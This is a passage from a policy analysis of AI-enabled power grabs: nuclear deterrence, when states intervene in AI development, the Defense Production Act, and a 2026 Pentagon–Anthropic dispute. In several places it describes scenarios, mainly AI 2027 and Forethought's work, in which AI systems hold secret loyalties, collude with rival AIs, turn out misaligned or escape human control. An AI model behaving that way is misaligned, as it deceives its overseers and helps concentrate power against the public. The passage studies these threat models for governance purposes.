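Even a good defensive AI might not help against a coup. When Filan asked Davidson why other people wouldn't use AI to stop the plotter, Davidson said they would have worse AI if the plotter had exclusive access, and nowhere to use it under singular loyalty. A legislature could have an excellent AI but couldn't install it in robots that belong to the executive. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China has the world's second-best AI, but that AI is secretly working with the best one. Defenders need tools that are roughly as good as the attacker's, independent of the attacker, and connected to forces that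 can resist.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence is an obstacle to one country dominating another, because each side can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike of its own. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, call deterrence central to how the United States and the Soviet Union avoided total war. A leader in AI that wanted to dictate to a nuclear power would have to remove almost all of that power's ability to retaliate.

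Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As an example of what better technology can already do, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles.

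That example also shows that missile defence must be nearly perfect. If 1% of 300 missiles get through, three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. Surprise attacks have the same difficulty. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. To be reasonably safe, the attacker would need both a near-perfect strike and near-perfect missile defence. If each launcher had one missile and the defence stopped 99% of those launched, the chance of a hit would fall to about 1%. But this assumes that failures are independent. One mistake about how submarines hide could spare the whole fleet, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions.

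Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who worked on technology and national security, wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article on the future of mutual assured destruction. They think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026). They agree that the stakes are very high, since a state that could escape deterrence might have an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate others.

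Other analysts disagree about whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead could make a disarming first strike feasible and end a great-power war within hours. Edward Geist expects AI to improve deception as well as detection, and says it could be a "fog of war machine" that helps a country hide its weapons (quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*). Buterin's point about defenders applies here too, because a country that was behind in AI might still make convincing decoys.

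A lead could also be dangerous before it was large enough to defeat deterrence. According to Perry World House, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that the prospect of a rival's superintelligence could tempt a great power into a preventive strike. In *AI 2027*, the leading country considers a similar strike, and the Pentagon plans to attack Chinese data centres. A developer's government would have to survive this period before it could use any decisive advantage.

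Nuclear deterrence doesn't protect a government from a coup at home. The government can't fire missiles at its own capital, and whoever seizes the state may also gain control of the missiles. Forethought warns that a coup in the country with the best AI could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world. But those leaders would face the same problem as the United States in Aschenbrenner's scenario, because the other nuclear powers could still strike back.

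## When and how the state steps in

Every route to power described so far involves a government, and a lead is worth much less if officials act while they can still switch the computers off. The scenarios differ widely on when officials act. Tegmark's Omega Team never faces a government that knows what it is dealing with. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take charge through a national effort, which he calls "The Project", before the intelligence explosion begins.

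| Scenario | What prompts the state | When it acts | Its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Team | Nothing, because no official suspects an AI | Never | Absent |
| Kastner's story | Growing calls for oversight | A few months after the AI becomes secretly loyal | Captured by the chief executive |
| *AI 2027* | The pace of research, then a leak | During the intelligence explosion | OpenBrain's partner, then its co-manager |
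| The Project | A frightening demonstration, or the exposure of Chinese spying | By 2027 or 2028, before the intelligence explosion | Director of a national project |
| Forethought's head-of-state coup | A crisis with a rival power | While the army is automating | The usurper |

### Why officials wait

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, secrecy explains only part of the government's delay, since some officials know about OpenBrain's withheld models from the start. By May, the President and his advisers agree that human-level AI is probably imminent but disagree about what would follow. While AI only doubles or triples the pace of research, people can dismiss it as being like good personal assistants, so officials spend these months on security. They change their minds in August, when AI systems plainly dominate the research.

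In *AI 2027*, the White House mostly helps OpenBrain. Rival companies ask in July for rules that would slow the leader, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. In August the administration tightens chip export controls and offers job training and unemployment insurance to a public that dislikes AI. Its contingency plans include giving OpenBrain the data centres of trailing American companies if China threatens the American lead. A smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI escapes human control. The intelligence agencies mainly fear that it would ally itself with a foreign adversary, and the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

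Tabletop exercises can test part of this. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee and recommend a response to an acute crisis involving frontier AI. Such exercises can show what people propose once they face a crisis, but not how long a real administration would take to call the meeting, because the organisers call it. Most of the delay in *AI 2027* comes before that point. The players also don't have to answer to voters or defend their decisions in court, so they may act more boldly than real officials would.

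### The Oversight Committee

The October leak brings in people outside the partnership. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain's executives and members of its alignment team. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House, already nervous, worries that the AI may be misaligned, that a private company with its own aims is becoming too powerful, and that people are losing their jobs.

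The White House responds without a new law. It expands the defence contract that OpenBrain has had since 2026 to set up the Oversight Committee, in which several government employees sit alongside the company's leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up after intense protests by the company's employees. It then announces that OpenBrain used to be out of control and now has proper oversight.

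The committee is a weak check, partly because the people it oversees are also members and because it relies on the company's own staff to explain the evidence. Some researchers ask it to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the case is inconclusive and that, with DeepCent two months behind, a slowdown would give up the lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise of extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the vote as 6–4 in either direction but don't say how the ten votes are split between company and government. If executives held six, the officials could not stop the company on their own.

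Time lost to deliberation also matters far more in October than it would have earlier. With a progress multiplier of 50, two weeks of discussion are equivalent to about 23 months of algorithmic progress at the ordinary rate. In February, when the multiplier was 3, the same two weeks would have been equivalent to six weeks.

In the slowdown ending, the state goes much further. OpenBrain spends October training a weaker but safer model, and DeepCent catches up. To protect the American position, the President negotiates with the heads of the other leading American companies, who accept a soft form of nationalisation in return for places in the combined project. He then uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the five largest followers' advanced AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. American companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power,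 but only 50% is easy to combine.

This raises OpenBrain's advantage in computing power over DeepCent from 2:1 to 5:1. According to the polls Kokotajlo and Lifland used, a researcher with a tenth of the computing power works at about 40% of the usual pace. If the same relationship holds in the other direction, 2.5 times the computing power would make research about 1.4 times as fast, not 2.5 times. That is still enough to rebuild a lead slowly. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

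The President sits on the enlarged committee. Under the revised Spec, the AI puts the committee's formally approved orders above those of any individual leader. Within about a month of the leak, the government has gone from buying OpenBrain's AI to sharing command of it. The new members who have thought least about superintelligence gain little, because they accept titles that will hardly matter a few months later.

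### What the Defense Production Act permits

The Defense Production Act is a Korean War-era law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains the three powers in its first title that could be used to compel an AI company:

- **Priority.** The government can move its orders ahead of everyone else's. Applied to AI, this would mean first access to the product that other customers already use. Agencies use this power routinely, and its legality is well established.
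- **Compelled contracts.** The President can require a company to accept and carry out a contract if he finds it capable of doing so.
- **Allocation.** The President can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence.

During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. During the Covid pandemic, it redirected medical supplies. Courts have hardly tested the two broader powers. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used allocation since the 1950s. A separate part of the Act lets the government gather information. President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, in an order that has since been rescinded.

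Of these powers, allocation comes closest to what the President does in the slowdown ending. Data-centre capacity could plausibly count as a service or a facility. However, closing five companies' main projects and giving their machines to a competitor goes much further than rationing copper among manufacturers. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that this would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. Their plot depends on the companies accepting token payments and not suing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which examines how to make a single government-run project safe, says only that the Act may make such a takeover possible.

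Lawyers mainly disagree about whether the government can make a company supply something it doesn't already sell. Some federal agencies think it can. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant this power clearly, and the Act's regulations let a company refuse orders for items it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague laws, and recently struck down the core of the emergency tariffs on those grounds.

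If the government demanded a model without the supplier's contractual limits on its use, officials would argue that the model is the same product on different terms, and the company would answer that the limits are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government here. If officials ordered the company to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, the result would look much more like a new product, and the company could also argue that the order forced it to express values it rejects.

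This distinction matters for a coup by a head of state, because a president who wanted AI that obeyed even illegal orders would probably have to demand retraining, which has the weakest support under the Act. But he might not need to win in court. The Act carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest while it asked a judge to intervene. Baker also notes that the possibility of an order can be enough leverage.

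When Rozenshtein wrote his analysis in February 2026, Congress had extended the Act through September of that year. The administration continued to spend money under another of the Act's titles. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), the President announced plans in October to provide up to $150 million for domestic petroleum. These subsidies are much less drastic than compulsion, but they show how broadly national defence can be interpreted. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for supporting favoured industries.

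### "The Project"

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to step in deliberately, rather than in a panic as it does in *AI 2027*. On his timetable, the mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the national project is under way by 2027 or 2028. The intelligence explosion follows in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

He thinks two developments would push the government to act. As AI improves, scientists, executives and officials would come to agree that superintelligence is near, much as physicists came to agree that an atomic bomb was possible. Then a shock would follow, such as an AI helping novices make biological weapons, an AI hacking critical systems by itself, or the government discovering that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading laboratories.

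Aschenbrenner suggests that the Project could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than ordinary nationalisation. It might be a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies. The laboratories would agree to merge "voluntarily", a word he puts in ironic quotation marks. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He points out that companies would still have an unusually large role for such a dangerous technology, whereas private contractors make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one.

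He expects the state to take over partly because he doubts that any private company could keep its models secure from China. He also thinks that competing companies would find it hard to slow down together when safety required it. In his view, regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week, and only a state could persuade or force other countries not to build dangerous systems of their own.

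But his argument most relevant to this report is that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, no chief executive should control it, just as none controls the nuclear arsenal. A company that had automated most of its research could stage a coup without its employees' help. The state at least has courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, and these have lasted for centuries. He writes that special governance arrangements at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

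Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a prediction, and admits that the government may do the job badly. The timing is the weakest part, because his two precedents suggest different speeds. In early 2020, the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress soon approved spending worth more than 10% of national income. The government took much longer to commit to the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter reached the President in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began in December 1941.

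If the government responded to Agent-3's arrival in March 2027 as quickly as it did to Covid, it would act in April. If it moved as slowly as it did on the atomic bomb, it would act in 2029, when both countries already have armies of drones in the race ending. Covid may be too hopeful a comparison, because everyone could see the hospitals filling up. An internal lead grows inside a few buildings, and the people who know most about it have reasons to stay quiet. Aschenbrenner himself says the government would need a couple of years to improve security and prepare its officials, so starting late would defeat much of the purpose of stepping in.

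### Whether race talk causes the race

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman rejects Aschenbrenner's claim that what he describes is inevitable. He uses securitisation theory, from international relations, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when people with authority persuade others to treat it as a threat to survival. The amount of harm doesn't decide this. Nobody would expect a country to bomb a neighbour's power station because its pollution killed ten people a year across the border, but many people would expect the country to retaliate if a missile killed five.

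Once people accept something as a threat to survival, they accept measures they would normally reject. Futerman therefore thinks it matters a great deal who is said to be in danger. He relies on Nathan Sears's study of how great powers dealt with possible threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that states tended to fail when they saw the issue as a contest between nations, but had some success when they saw it as a common danger, as with ozone.

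Futerman counts 31 mentions of national security in *Situational Awareness* and six of humanity. Three of its seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. Futerman warns that a country that believes it needs superintelligence to survive will race even without a serious competitor, and will find it politically hard to slow down later. Aschenbrenner hopes a large lead would make that slowdown possible.

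The word counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasises, but not whether anyone acted on it. Sears's cases are better evidence, though the direction of cause is unclear. Great powers may have talked about rivalry because they were already rivals, and ozone may have been easier to deal with because refrigerants could not help a country win a war. Official thinking did move in Aschenbrenner's direction. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that in 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI. The commission might have done so without Aschenbrenner's essay.

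*AI 2027* illustrates Futerman's mechanism well. In November, evidence of misalignment frightens China's leader into offering unprecedented concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. The rivalry is real, since China has stolen a model, but the President turns down the best offer he is likely to get because he sees the situation as a race.

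### One project or several

If the state takes over, it has to decide whether to merge the companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the effects of a merger and finds several unclear. A single project would end the race between Western companies, and pooling their computers might increase the lead over China. But China might respond by centralising too, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. Thieves would have fewer security systems to target but a stronger reason to attack them.

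The effect on power is easier to predict. A merger would remove the competitors best able to notice and expose misconduct. The merged project would no longer need to sell its newest AI to keep up with rivals, so the public would probably get worse access. It would also be more closely tied to the President, because an administration can work much more closely with one project than with five. For these reasons, Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, and that no one should be very confident of the opposite.

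A simple example shows the trade-off. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of building a dangerously misaligned AI, and each rival has a 30% chance of exposing a secret loyalty in the leader's AI. If all these chances are independent, the number of projects has the following effects:

| Western projects | At least one builds a dangerous AI | A rival exposes the leader's secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
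| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 51% |
| 5 | 41% | 76% |

More projects mean more chances of an accident, but also more people who might catch a plot. Both effects are probably smaller than this suggests. Companies use similar training methods, so their AI systems would tend to fail in similar ways, and a rival that is far behind may not be able to detect anything. In Kastner's story, for example, Agent-5 passes the rivals' inspection.

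Government control could come with protections. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and forbidding the project to buy media companies or lobby politicians. But a government can repeal its own rules, whereas competitors restrain one another because each wants to survive. Forethought has not seen a plan that would stop a single project from ignoring its limits once it became powerful enough.

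Aschenbrenner would reply that a private monopoly has even fewer checks. Both arguments can be right, because they compare a government project with different alternatives. If several companies would otherwise stay nearly level, merging them removes a real restraint. If one company is already far ahead, its competitors restrain it very little, and adding officials, courts and Congress could only help. Forethought accepts the second point, saying that centralising matters less if power would become concentrated anyway. The decision therefore depends heavily on the size of the internal lead, which is one of the things the government is least able to measure from outside.

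Neither private nor government control is safe if the army is automated. Aschenbrenner's list of checks on the state includes generals who refuse illegal orders, and Forethought explains in its work on coups how AI could replace them. A government project would then protect the country from the developer's chief executive but make a coup by the President easier.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

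Events in 2026 tested how an American administration treats a developer that refuses its terms. Anthropic supplied its AI, Claude, to the Pentagon under a contract that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) traces what followed from the court's opinion:

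| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
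| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full court to hear the case again |

Officials first threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Grantham-Philips explained in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* that this could have given the military wider use of Claude without Anthropic's agreement. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress had not passed the law to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). By the end of the week, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped this threat and chosen a supply chain designation and a government-wide ban instead. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were in tension, because the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while using the Defense Production Act implied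 that it was too important to do without.

The courts disagreed about whether the government could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a judge in California ruled against a parallel designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In the September ruling, which concerned a different law, the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing military work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that this gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed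 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

None of the scenarios includes a dispute quite like this one. In *AI 2027*, the government draws the leading developer closer and buys off the others, whereas the real government expelled one of the leading developers from government systems. The episode also counts against the assumption that companies will cooperate when the President asks. Other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but Anthropic was willing to lose the government's business and sue. If one of the five followers in the slowdown ending had done the same, OpenBrain might have waited a long time for that company's computers. By 20 November, when Morse wrote, Anthropic's exclusion had been in dispute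 for more than eight months, about as long as the nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence in *AI 2027*.

Both sides of the dispute fit Forethought's warnings better. The judges' concern about a supplier that could change an AI inside military systems resembles the fear of secret loyalties, although Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. A military that removes its suppliers' limits, meanwhile, has one fewer obstacle to misuse. "Any lawful use" excludes illegal orders on paper, but it leaves open who would refuse them if the soldiers were machines. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, so that neither the Pentagon nor a company decides alone.

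### Partnership without a merger

The administration preferred to cooperate with most of the industry. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes secret safety measures that officials and companies were working on in August, while lawmakers criticised the government's approach as improvised. On 29 September the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Vice President stressed that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

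The real government's position is close to the one in *AI 2027* between February and September, when officials know much more than the public and mostly act as the developer's partner. One difference is that the real government is dealing with several companies instead of backing one, but the secrecy is similar. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's framework a de facto licensing system for AI models, but the government had not published it by mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In *AI 2027*, America's allies are similarly left out until August, when they get limited access to Agent-3.

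The partnership also rests partly on threats. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who sits on the President's "super intelligence" task force, promised to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Such threats seem to justify Aschenbrenner's quotation marks around "voluntarily". An accord signed under threat could become the first step towards a national project, or it could remain a loose agreement that companies follow when it suits them.

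There were signs that the state might take a larger role. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported in June that part-ownership was possible. A minority stake would give the government a share of the profits and perhaps more information, but not the command of the AI that it gains in the slowdown ending. In November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argued that Washington must treat the leading laboratories' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. Aschenbrenner had made the same case two years earlier. That others still had to make it suggests that, at least on security, the government had not yet taken over the job he expects it to have by 2027 or 2028.
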